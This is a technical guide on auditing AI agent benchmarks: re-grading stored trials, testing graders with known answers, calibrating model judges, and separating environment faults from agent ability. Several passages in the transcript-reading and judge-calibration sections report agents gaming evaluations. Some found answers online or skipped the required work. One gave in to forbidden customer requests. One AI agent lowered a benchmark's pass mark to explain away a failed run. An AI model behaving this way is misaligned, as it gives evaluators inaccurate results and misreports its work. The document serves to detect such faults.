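The table of changed tasks and the list of differences usually suggest where to look. Some of the rules below come from published advice or documented cases. The others are inferences from how a benchmark's parts fit together, and nobody appears to have tested how often they hold.

| Symptom | Examine first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scores moved without new trials | Grader version, success criteria, method of averaging | Cases documented by Liu |
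| A task stays at 0% over many trials | Task instructions and grader | Advice from Anthropic and from El Filali and Bedar |
| More timeouts or crashes | Resource limits and leftovers from earlier trials | Mechanism described by Anthropic; the order is an inference |
| Changes confined to a few tasks | Files and graders for those tasks | Inference |
| All agents moved together | The instrument | Inference |
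| One agent moved alone | That agent's model, scaffold, settings and service | Inference |

If nobody ran the agent again, its behaviour cannot explain a change in score. However, the new score may be less accurate than the old one. Liu re-graded four files of trials from the telecom part of τ²-bench, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from a pass rate of 0.99 to 0.17. The files came from a "solo" mode, and replaying them required tools that normally belong to the customer. The re-grading command recognised this mode by one specific agent name, but these files had a slightly different one. The command left out the customer's tools, printed a warning for each failed call and still produced a score. A companion file with the expected name kept its original score, which isolated the name mismatch as the cause.

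The rule about tasks at 0% depends on how good the agent is and how many trials it had. Anthropic states it for frontier models and 100 trials. In the two sessions from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, 83 of the 128 tasks had no passes in eight trials, but the agent was a small one that passed about 20% of its trials overall. Most of those tasks were probably too hard for it. An agent can also fail all eight trials of a task it occasionally solves. With a 10% chance of success per trial, it would do so 43% of the time, but it would almost never fail 100 in a row.

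Results from other agents make the rule more reliable. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and that more capable agents failed relatively more often. A task that is merely difficult should become easier as agents improve. If better agents do worse on a task, the grader may be rejecting correct work.

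Timeouts and crashes often point to the environment, and El Filali and Bedar warn that failures from shared resources can look like a loss of capability. But the agent can also cause timeouts. A model that reasons for longer than its predecessor may be the first to hit an unchanged time limit. Kirgis and colleagues note that where timeouts cut many trials short, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in accuracy. Similarly, counting trials without a verdict would have grouped the two refusals in *AOS-Bench* with the infrastructure faults, although the model itself had stopped.

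When results change on only a few tasks, that suggests a repair to those tasks, such as the new success criteria for 14 airline tasks in τ²-bench, but chance can produce the same pattern. For the small coding agent, only 35 of the 128 tasks had mixed results over eight trials, so most of the random variation between its runs would have come from those 35. Before attributing a change to the task files, an evaluator should check whether the affected tasks had mixed results in earlier runs.

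When every agent's score on a benchmark shifts at once, the simplest explanation is a change to the grader or environment, because all the agents share them. But the agents may also share a scaffold. τ-bench comes with four, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that they treat errors differently. If a model sends a badly formed tool request, the tool-calling scaffold ends the trial, while the ReAct scaffold tolerates the error. An evaluator who switched every model from one to the other could therefore change all their scores without changing the grader or environment. The lack of a common shift doesn't rule out a grader or environment change either, because one repair can raise a strong agent's score and lower a weak agent's.

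A change in only one agent's score is the easiest to wrongly blame on the model. In the airline leaderboard that Liu audited, one scaffold scored badly because only half of its trials reached the grader. Anthropic describes another case, from METR's benchmark of long tasks. The instructions for several tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions, including Claude, failed, while models that ignored the stated target scored better. To an evaluator comparing the models, this would have looked like a weakness in Claude. The list of differences would not have shown the cause, because every model had the same tasks and grader.

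### Run the cheapest checks first

If the symptoms leave several suspects, the cost of testing them is a sensible way to decide the order.

Re-grading stored trials usually comes first. It needs no model calls when the grader is ordinary code, and Liu used it to audit two leaderboards in a few days. The evaluator should start by running the old grader on the old trials. If it does not reproduce the recorded verdicts, something is wrong with the stored files or the replay, and a comparison with the new grader would mean little. Liu ran this check on 1,951 airline trials that had reached the grader and reproduced every recorded result. Once the old verdicts are reproduced, any change under the new grader comes from the new grading code or criteria. Re-grading requires records complete enough to rebuild the environment's final state, and some benchmarks do not keep them.

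Running the reference solutions takes a little more work, because each one needs a working environment, but it still needs no model. Anthropic recommends having a reference solution for every task, to show that the task is solvable and that the grader is set up correctly. If one fails, the fault lies in the task, the environment, the grader or the solution itself. If the solutions passed last year and fail today, the environment is a likely cause. A pass is less informative, because the grader may accept the reference solution and still reject other correct answers.

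Re-running the agent takes far more compute. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) for 120 runs of 500 tasks, or about 213 million tokens per run. At that rate, comparing two agents with the nine runs each needed to detect a 2-point difference would take about 3.8 billion tokens. It makes sense to find out whether the grader works before running trials that it will have to grade.

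The agent should come first, however, when the list of differences shows a new service, scaffold or setting but an identical instrument, or when stored transcripts contain signs of a fault in how the service ran the model. El Filali and Bedar describe several such faults that produce no error message. A service may drop the end of a long prompt, so the model never sees part of the task. An evaluator may send instructions in a format the model did not learn in training, or rely on default sampling settings that differ between software packages. Re-grading cannot detect any of these faults because it only judges what the agent did.

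Stored trials and reference solutions will remain available, but a company may update or withdraw a model that it offers as a service. If the old version is about to disappear, the evaluator should run it on the current grader and environment first, even before finishing the checks that take less work.

### Read transcripts, passes as well as failures

Reading transcripts takes little compute but a lot of human time. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation in detail and read some transcripts. When a score has changed, the table of changed tasks shows where to begin. The reviewer should read some trials from tasks that went from fail to pass and some from tasks that went from pass to fail, plus a random sample of passes and failures from unchanged tasks.

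Kirgis and colleagues show how much a careful reading can find. They studied the airline part of τ-bench, using trials from 13 models that all ran in the same simple tool-calling scaffold. After looking through transcripts of suspicious tasks, they wrote instructions for two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge failed trials. The judges could blame the benchmark only if the agent had followed the airline's policy and done what the customer reasonably wanted, and they had to cite evidence from the transcript. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

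They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the reference solution conflicted with the airline's written policy, for instance by cancelling a ticket the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as a request to cancel a reservation without saying which one. The other eight had faults in the database, the tools or the grader. In one, the tool for upgrading a customer's cabin changed only the price.

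When the researchers excluded the flawed tasks, the average pass^5 (five passes in five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which they describe as capability that the original benchmark had hidden. If the first figure covers all 50 tasks, the average on the 25 excluded tasks was only 1.6%. Removing half the tasks nearly doubles an average when those tasks added almost nothing to it, whatever caused the failures. The result supports only the narrower claim that agents hardly ever passed the flawed tasks consistently. It doesn't show how often they would pass repaired versions.

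In three of the tasks that the researchers classed as ambiguous, the simulated customer made a mistake. It departed from the script and booked a new flight in task 13, confused the direction of a flight in task 23, and cancelled a reservation instead of asking for a certificate in task 37. In such a trial, the agent may do exactly what the customer asks and still fail, because the final database does not match the reference. Reviewers cannot detect the customer's mistake from the verdict or from a reference solution, which runs without a customer.

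These mistakes are easy to miss, even when reviewers are looking for them. A separate team at Amazon had already reviewed the same 50 tasks by hand, and it flagged task 23 but not 13 or 37. Each of the two judge models also missed one of the three. Across the benchmark's 50 tasks, the two human reviews agreed on 41, including 20 that both flagged. Of the other nine, Kirgis and colleagues alone flagged five and Amazon alone flagged four. This much disagreement suggests that at least two people should read any transcript that will decide whether a task counts as broken.

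Of the 25 tasks the researchers had labeled flawed, GPT-5 as a judge found 23 but also flagged 12 other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged nine others. The researchers had started their manual check from automated labels, which may have made the judges look more accurate than they were. An evaluator could reasonably use such a judge to choose which transcripts to read first, but not to change verdicts without human review.

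Another limitation of the judging instructions was that their first step was to stop if the trial had passed, so this part of the study could not find false passes. An agent that does nothing passes many of the airline tasks, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that it also passes five of the 115 tasks in τ-bench's retail part. A reader would immediately notice an empty transcript marked as a pass.

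Other false passes look more like real work. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from earlier studies. In one example, agents passed tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark by finding the answers in online blogs. In another, an agent was supposed to run code to reproduce a scientific figure but passed by reading text files instead. If such behaviour became more common after a model update, an agent's score could rise without any change to the instrument, and someone who read only the failures would miss it.

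Passes can also differ in ways that matter to the agent's users. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often agents gave in on 13 tasks where the simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores on the sound tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

The rarer the error an evaluator needs to rule out, the more transcripts they need to read. If a random sample of 30 passes contains no false ones, the true share of false passes could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit below 5% takes about 60 transcripts with no false passes, and lowering it below 1% takes about 300.

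## Checking the grader

An evaluator who suspects the grader is faulty first has to confirm that it ran, and can then test it on work whose correct verdict is already known.

### Confirm that the grader ran

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public website that compares models and scaffolds on several agent benchmarks. It published results for nine models in two scaffolds on the airline part of τ-bench. The Tool-Calling scaffold is specific to the benchmark, while HAL built the Generalist scaffold for all kinds of tasks. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and it scored lower with eight of the nine models. A reader would naturally conclude that using a general-purpose scaffold lowers accuracy on specialised work.

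Liu traced the gap to how conversations ended. Generalist runs its own loop to the end, sends the customer one closing message and exits. If the agent had transferred the customer to a human, the transfer triggered the grader. Otherwise, the simulated customer usually did not reply with the stop signal that τ-bench waits for, so the trial never formally ended and HAL stored a zero. This is why the grader ran on only 51% of Generalist's trials, against 98% of Tool-Calling's.

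The ungraded trials had not run out of steps. They ended with a message to the customer, after a median of nine actions. Liu graded them afterwards by replaying the agents' recorded tool calls in the same version of the environment and applying the benchmark's own rule to the result. Generalist's pooled accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Tool-Calling's barely moved, and the 13-point gap became a tie. These are five of the nine models:

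| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, by 3 points or less for five of them. It leads by about 10 points for the other two, which is why the pooled scores tie. Each model had only one or two runs of about 41 trials, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

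Most of the rise to 0.43 came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. The benchmark passes these whenever the database ends up unchanged, even if the agent didn't help the customer, so not all of the rise is evidence of solved tasks. Tool-Calling's trials benefited from the same rule, so the comparison between the scaffolds is still fair. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 newly passed trials, the agent had made the required change itself, so these were clearly false failures.

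On trials that the grader had already judged, the replay reproduced 97% of the verdicts for Tool-Calling and 84% of those for Generalist. In almost all of the Generalist disagreements, the grader had recorded a pass and the replay gave a fail, so Generalist's corrected score may be too low. The scaffolds also have different step limits, and Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the model's instructions, while an agent in Generalist has to open a file to read it. The tie therefore applies to these two scaffolds as built and does not rule out that generality lowers scores.

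Liu's own audit contained an error too. The grader leaves a copy of the reference actions in the record, and Liu used this copy to recognise graded trials, but at first looked for it only at the end of the record. In 73 Generalist trials, the only copy was in the middle. Liu later published a correction to the figures already sent to HAL.

Liu reported the problem on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced it on their own archive and added notices dated 5 October to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist scores as lower bounds that are not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. The scores have not changed, and copies made before October carry no warning.

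Evaluators can run the same check on their own logs by counting how many of each agent's trials have a verdict from the grader. If a share g of trials reached the grader and the rest count as zeros, the score with every trial graded lies between the recorded score and that score plus (1 − g). This range runs from 0.30 to about 0.79 for Generalist but is only 2 points wide for Tool-Calling. When two agents' ranges overlap, evaluators can't safely rank them until the missing trials are graded.

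The graded fraction also matters when a benchmark leaves ungraded trials out of its scores. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional spreadsheet work, runs up to five attempts per task and excludes any that end in an error, including those that reach the 60-minute time limit. An agent that times out on three of five attempts at a task is scored on the other two. If it tends to time out when it is struggling, the exclusions will inflate its score.

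### Give it answers with known verdicts

A grader should pass the reference solution, fail an agent that does nothing, and pass a correct answer in a different but acceptable form.

Zhu and colleagues included tests of this kind in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they based on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist has 43 items, according to ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. One part covers whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Another covers whether a recorded pass means that the agent completed the task, and a third covers how the benchmark reports its results. Of the ten benchmarks the researchers checked, seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

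**The reference solution must pass.** The checklist recommends automating the reference solution so that evaluators can repeat the test. They need to repeat it because a grader that is correct on release can be wrong a year later. In OSWorld, which tests agents on operating a computer, part of the grader finds items on live websites by their position in the page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, making a leading open-source agent's score on that section 28 points too low. Running the reference solutions every month would probably have exposed the broken tasks before anyone attributed the low scores to the agents.

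**An agent that does nothing must fail.** On impossible tasks, τ-bench's grader passes the empty agent described earlier. These tasks make up 38% of the airline part and, according to Zhu and colleagues, 6% of the retail part. The database is in the right state, but the agent has not served the customer, who never gets a reply. The grader therefore needs another criterion, such as whether the agent told the customer why the change was not allowed.

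Until someone adds that criterion, the empty agent's score should appear next to the others. It shouldn't be subtracted from them, because an agent that scores 40% on the airline tasks may have passed many of the possible tasks and made forbidden changes in the impossible ones.

The same test can also be run with agents that do something irrelevant or merely say the right thing. A grader that searches a reply for certain words may accept a sentence that negates them, or a reply that covers many possible answers. A grader that looks for a trace of an action may pass an agent whose action had no effect. Zhu and colleagues found that the grader in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, looked for a command in a log without checking that the command had run. This had inflated measured performance by 32.5 points. They found another fault in the benchmark because agents passed one kind of task suspiciously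 often, and success rates fell by 10% after they fixed it.

**The grader must accept every answer that the instructions allow.** On CORE-Bench, according to Anthropic, the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The rejection would have been fair if the instructions had asked for six decimal places, and Zhu and colleagues also count a breach of a stated format as a real failure. For tasks that change a database, the checklist requires the reference to cover every end state a successful agent could reach. For example, if a customer wants the cheapest flight and two flights tie for the lowest price, the grader has to accept either booking.

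Failed trials by strong agents are a good place to look for correct answers that the grader rejects. Each one should be tested alongside a similar wrong answer, because a repair that removes false failures can easily introduce false passes. For example, a number check loosened to accept 96.12 should still reject 96.21.

### Check that grading changes nothing

A grader can return the right verdict and still leave the environment in the wrong state. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) developed eight checks that cover this failure, among others. To use them, the evaluator must be able to set up a fresh environment, record its state in a comparable form, and call the grader.

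| Type of check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| State | Grading a trial leaves the graded state unchanged |
| State | Grading the same trial twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state |
| State | The order in which trials are graded does not affect the verdicts |
| State | If the grader crashes, it restores the state and reports the error |
| State | When a trial ends, the environment keeps the state the agent left, and nothing adds further actions to the record |
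| Known answer | A trial that achieves nothing fails, and so does one that gives the required information without making the required changes |
| Known answer | The reference solution passes |
| Known answer | An accepted alternative spelling of a required output passes |

Chen tested the checks by deliberately breaking graders. The 21 broken versions covered seven classes of defect, including a grader that passes every trial, one that ignores the database and one whose verdicts depend on earlier trials. Chen put each version into τ-bench's retail part, its airline part and an artificial domain written for the study, which gave 63 combinations. In six of these, Chen's probes found no difference in behaviour between the broken grader and the correct one. The checks detected 54 of the remaining 57 and raised no false alarms on the correct grader.

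The checks missed the same defect in all three settings, a grader that hides its own crashes. The crash check detected no crash, so it returned "not applicable". Chen devised all 57 defects, so the detection rate of 54 out of 57 is not an estimate of the share of unknown defects the checks would find.

Several checks overlapped, but the state checks and the known-answer checks could not replace each other. A grader that passes everything can leave the database intact, so the state checks would not catch it, and the known-answer checks could miss a grader that gives correct verdicts and then corrupts the database.

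The checks also exposed a real defect in how Chen's evaluation harness worked with τ-bench. The benchmark's grading function resets the database to run the reference solution and returns the right verdict, but it never restores the agent's database. The benchmark's own results were unaffected because its runner uses that verdict and does not read the database again. Chen's harness graded trials separately after the session had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's result. It was therefore comparing the reference solution with itself, so even an agent that made no changes and said goodbye passed the database check.

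Chen describes this as an integration failure. The unsafe side effect was in the benchmark, and the second reading was in Chen's code. The failure is not evidence that published τ-bench scores are too high, but other evaluation harnesses could fail the same way because the benchmark does not specify what may read the database after grading.

The defect affected 4,320 trials, in which four agents attempted 30 retail tasks under different versions of the simulated customer. Chen could not reproduce the trials by rerunning the agents, because the model provider offered neither fixed model versions nor a way to repeat random choices. Instead, Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database, and all 33,402 tool responses matched the originals exactly. The 137 trials that had stopped at the step limit had never gone through the faulty grading path, and the replay reproduced all of their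 verdicts.

The number of trials that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires the agent to give the customer certain information, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. On that measure, 1,244 trials changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. About 83% of the trials that should have failed had therefore been recorded as passes.

| Agent's model | Recorded success | Corrected success | Change in points |
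|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score, but it led Qwen3.7-Plus by only 0.28 points (interval −0.82 to 1.38). After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus led it by 8.8 points (2.0 to 15.6) and Qwen3.8-Max led it by 7.6 points (0.5 to 14.7). The defect had hidden both of these leads. The two Qwen models were too close to separate. These results cover 30 tasks and one company's service, so they are weak evidence of how the models compare elsewhere.

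The same grading function also caused the contaminated records described earlier, in which the grader's actions appear as the agent's. These records can make a later re-grade wrong. Liu replayed the recorded actions for airline tasks whose reference solution had at least two actions other than those that end a trial. The replay reproduced the stored verdict in 70% of the records, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. Liu recommends labelling every action with who took it, and having the grader run the reference solution in a separate environment or write to a separate list.

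Chen suggests that every evaluation harness routinely run two of the state checks. The first grades a finished trial twice and compares the verdicts, and the second confirms that the environment still contains what the agent left there. Both can run without a model or a person, and either one would have caught this defect.

The full set of checks does not work on every benchmark. Chen tried it on a second one but could not estimate a detection rate, because that benchmark builds its reference end state only inside its own software and an outside program could not reconstruct it. Three of the benchmark's 21 held-out tasks looked usable but turned out to be false positives caused by the same problem. Only the maintainers may be able to test such a benchmark's grader fully.

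### Compare the instructions with the criteria

A grader can pass all of these tests and still apply a rule that the agent was never given. Reference solutions often don't reveal this because their writers know what the grader checks for.

METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task an agent can complete. Some of the tasks it uses, such as improving a classifier, have numerical results. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses the public part of METR's task set HCAST, explains that most of the tasks return a pass or a fail, and that each of the others has a threshold for converting its numerical score into a pass or a fail. The instructions and the grading code must then be consistent about whether a score exactly at the threshold passes.

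In the METR tasks mentioned earlier, the instructions told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. If that score is 0.90, an agent that stops there fails, though 0.91 would pass. In code, the difference can be just ">" instead of "≥". A reference solution that scores 0.95 would pass under either comparison, so running it would not reveal the problem.

Anthropic reported the fault and had an interest in finding it, because the fault made Claude lose passes. It does not say how many tasks were affected or how much any score changed. More generally, METR (2026) reports that when it revised its task set, it changed or removed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring code had errors or agents could get a high score without doing the work.

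Thresholds can also come from people whose instructions differed from the agent's. For RE-Bench, a group of machine-learning research tasks that METR also uses, people had eight hours to get the highest score they could. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that METR later set the pass mark from the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours. A person told to maximise a score has a reason to continue past that average, but an agent told to reach it can stop there. A comparison of their scores would partly reflect the difference in instructions.

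The evaluator can catch these mismatches by listing everything the grader requires and checking that the instructions state each requirement. In Anthropic's example from Terminal-Bench, a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place. For a numerical threshold, it also helps to grade made-up results just below, exactly on and just above it. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which they can do only if the instructions contain the grader's rule.

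Changing the grader to accept the stated score would need only a re-grade, while rewording the instructions would need a re-run.

### Compare model graders with people

Code cannot easily judge the analysis in a spreadsheet or a written explanation, so many benchmarks use a language model as the grader. These graders can make elementary mistakes. ddkang reports that in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the grader accepted an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes" for the length of a journey when the correct answer was 63 minutes.

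*GDP.xlsx* has its judge write its reasoning before each verdict and link every failure to a specific part of the response. The judge may run code to verify a claim but may not finish the agent's work. Anthropic recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate judge for each aspect of the work. These measures may reduce errors, but evaluators still need calibration to measure the errors that remain. In calibration, people grade a sample of the same trials, and the evaluator compares their verdicts with the judge's.

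The evaluator should count false passes and false failures separately. Suppose people find that 80 of an agent's 100 trials are correct, and the judge passes 76 of those and 8 of the 20 incorrect ones. The judge agrees with the people on 88% of trials and gives the agent a score of 84% instead of 80%, even though it passes 40% of the incorrect trials. With the same error rates, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time would score 51%. The sample therefore needs enough correct and enough incorrect trials to estimate both rates.

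*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison at Meta. Its coding benchmarks were built from changes that the company's engineers had already made. GPT-5.5 scored each agent's patch from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the engineers' patch, and a patch passed if it reached a set threshold. Three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts on 30 tasks and rated 40 as correct, 13 as arguable and 5 as wrong. All five wrong verdicts failed patches that should have passed. In each case, the task description left out details of the engineers' patch, such as particular values, and the agent lost marks for not guessing them.

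With a sample of 58, the true share of wrong verdicts could be from about 4% to 19%, even if the verdicts were independent. Only one engineer reviewed each task, so the study cannot show how often two would have agreed. The engineers also saw the models' names and the judge's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to accept the judge's verdicts. Asking engineers to decide before they see the judge's verdict would reduce this bias.

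Known-answer tests work on model judges too. Shahidi and colleagues gave their judge the engineers' own patches for 142 tasks, and it passed all of them. It rejected every patch that only added a comment, belonged to another task or was filler of the right length. Patches containing only the first half of the changed files passed between 8% and 28% of the time. Partly finished work is probably a better test of a judge than patches that do none of the task, since real agents often produce partly finished work.

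Stronger models scoring higher than weaker ones is weak evidence that a grader works, though some evaluators use it as a check. When Shahidi and colleagues replaced their judge with one that read only the agent's description of its work, and never the code, all five pairs of models still came out in the expected order by average score. But the replacement judge passed between 90% and 96% of each model's attempts, while the real judge passed between 64% and 73%.

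Changing the judge can also shift every score. On two other benchmarks from the same team, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the agents identically, but Claude scored them about 11.5 points higher. Under a fixed pass mark, a judge that gives higher scores would pass more of the same work. Someone who compared older scores from GPT-5.5 with newer ones from Claude could easily mistake the difference for progress. The identical ranking is reassuring, but it comes from only two benchmarks and may not hold for agents whose scores are closer together.

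When replacing a judge, the evaluator can have the old and new judges grade the same stored trials, compare each with human verdicts, and set a new pass mark if necessary. Having each judge grade some trials twice helps distinguish the effect of changing judges from the ordinary variation in each judge's verdicts. In the tests at Meta, up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs, although these changes had almost no effect on the overall variation in scores.

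Adjusting the pass mark until the scores look right is risky. In one of Meta's benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because someone had entered an invalid model name. The AI agent building the benchmark attributed the score to low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. Shahidi and colleagues later withdrew their approval of that version. They now check that trials ran normally before reading the scores, and keep the judge fixed unless evidence from outside the benchmark justifies changing it. *EverydayBench* requires an overall score of at least 85% and a minimum score on every part, and tests how much its results depend on those thresholds.

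Human review can help even when the main grader is code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which the model may have scored high without doing the task. Several people then check the flagged runs and agree on any new scores. This process targets only false passes, so an evaluator who adopts it also needs to check some failed trials.

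METR also found that agents score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole rather than by an algorithm. Part of that drop may come from stricter criteria, as with the maintainers' reviews of SWE-bench patches. Calibrating a judge against people measures the judge's errors only if both apply the same criteria.

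## Checking the environment

Running reference solutions tests the environment as well as the grader. When a run fails, the evaluator needs to know why, because even a perfect grader cannot pass correct work if the container crashes first.

### Run the reference solution without a model

The evaluator starts a clean copy of the environment, applies the reference solution, runs the grader, and repeats this several times. The evaluator then does the same with an empty solution, which should fail every time. Any failure of the reference solution belongs to one of five classes.

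| Failure | What the log shows | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A process or the whole container stopped early | Memory limit |
| Timeout | The run was still working when time ran out | Time limit, slow start-up, overloaded processors |
| Missing dependency | A package, file or command does not exist | Container build, list of package versions |
| Network fault | A download or web request failed | Blocked access, rate limits, dead links |
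| Wrong verdict | Everything ran, and the grader still failed the solution | Task files, grader |

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They tried each reference patch and an empty patch three times, in fresh containers with about 8 GB of memory and no network access. On 113 tasks, the reference patch always passed and the empty one always failed. Four of the other seven tasks came from one JavaScript project whose tests needed more than 8 GB. One task failed only because it had to download packages. In the last two, the reference patch failed even when the researchers supplied the packages it asked for. More memory would probably have fixed most of the seven, so the 6% total alone would be a misleading count of broken tasks.

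Three runs are enough to find a fault that always occurs, but they may miss an intermittent one. An environment that fails one run in ten has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. When Ding and colleagues tested 63 more tasks, one reference patch crashed in one of its three runs. The same crash also occurred with agents' patches that the official grader had accepted. Retrying until the reference solution passes would hide this kind of fault. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that allows up to ten retries. An environment that fails half the time would almost certainly pass at least once in that many attempts.

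### What a passing reference solution leaves unproved

The reference solution applies a finished change and uses only the memory and time that change needs, while an agent has to explore, install packages and run tests repeatedly. The reference solution also runs without a simulated customer, which may make mistakes.

Evaluators often run reference solutions one at a time, so they learn little about how the environment behaves under load. Zhu and colleagues cite a case in WebArena where rate limits on the benchmark's websites prevented agents from solving tasks. A single reference run might never reach such a limit, so it makes sense to run as many reference solutions at once as there will be agents.

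An environment can also be built so closely around the reference solution that other correct solutions fail in it. Some Go tasks in SWE-bench Pro download packages during grading. To grade them offline, a maintainer can store the packages the reference solution needs in advance. Ding and colleagues built such a store for 11 tasks in which the reference patch changes a package version, and the reference patch passed on all 11. Of 15 agent patches that the official grader had accepted, six failed because they needed packages that were not in the store. All six passed once the researchers added those packages.

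The researchers chose these 11 tasks because they expected trouble, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. In their larger sample, switching off the network caused no failures among 59 accepted Go patches, though the true rate could still be almost 5%. Replaying earlier agents' accepted patches is a good addition to the reference-solution test because it needs computing time but no model calls or new human judgements.

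### Anthropic's resource experiment

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much memory and processor limits affect scores. In early 2026, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and found that its scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

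The software that runs containers reserves a certain amount of a resource such as memory for each container in advance, called the *guaranteed allocation*, and shuts the container down if it reaches a second amount, called the *kill limit*. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends one amount per task, and Anthropic had used that amount for both. If both are 4 GB, the software shuts down a container that briefly needs 4.1 GB, even if it uses 2 GB the rest of the time. The service behind the public leaderboard let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

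Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same.

| Setting | Trials ending in infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | No change distinguishable from chance (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

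Errors fell each time the limit was raised, but the score barely changed up to 3x. Most of the trials that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the memory limit while pursuing an approach that would not have worked. Between 3x and no cap, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. With plenty of memory, the agent could install large packages, start many processes at once and run demanding test suites.

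One task, bn-fit-modify, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore affects which models pass as well as how many trials pass.

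Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench. It gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems and ran each problem 10 times. Scores rose with each increase in memory, but the total gain was only 1.54 points. SWE-bench tasks use fewer resources, so one would expect a smaller effect.

The limits matter much less when there is only a finished patch to test. Ding and colleagues re-ran 1,929 stored evaluations of coding patches with a quarter of a processor instead of four processors. Only two verdicts changed, both on one task whose results already varied between identical runs.

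### Telling a repaired environment from an easier one

Repairing the environment removes failures that the agent did not cause, whereas giving the agent new ways to succeed makes the test easier. Both changes raise the score, but only the repair makes it a more accurate measure of the original task.

The error rates put a limit on how much a repair can add. Suppose that infrastructure errors end a share e₁ of trials before the change and e₂ after it, and that a share q of the rescued trials then pass. If the change affects nothing else, the score rises by

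q(e₁ − e₂),

which cannot be more than e₁ − e₂. In Anthropic's experiment, the comparison looks like this:

| Step | Largest gain from rescued trials alone | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1x to 3x | 3.7 points | About 2 points, within noise |
| 3x to no cap | 1.6 points | Almost 4 points |
| 1x to no cap | 5.3 points | 6 points |

The gain from the first step is consistent with a repair, but the gain from the second is too large to be only that. Anthropic therefore draws the line at 3x, though its position is uncertain. A gain of 2 points with p = 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true effect of going from 1x to 3x could be anything from a 3-point fall to a 7-point rise. If the second step was about as noisy, its gain might also have come from rescued trials. The last row of the table is stronger evidence. Rescued trials could have produced 5.3 points only if nearly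 all of them had passed, and Anthropic saw that most of the trials that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. At least part of the 6-point gain must therefore have come from an easier test.

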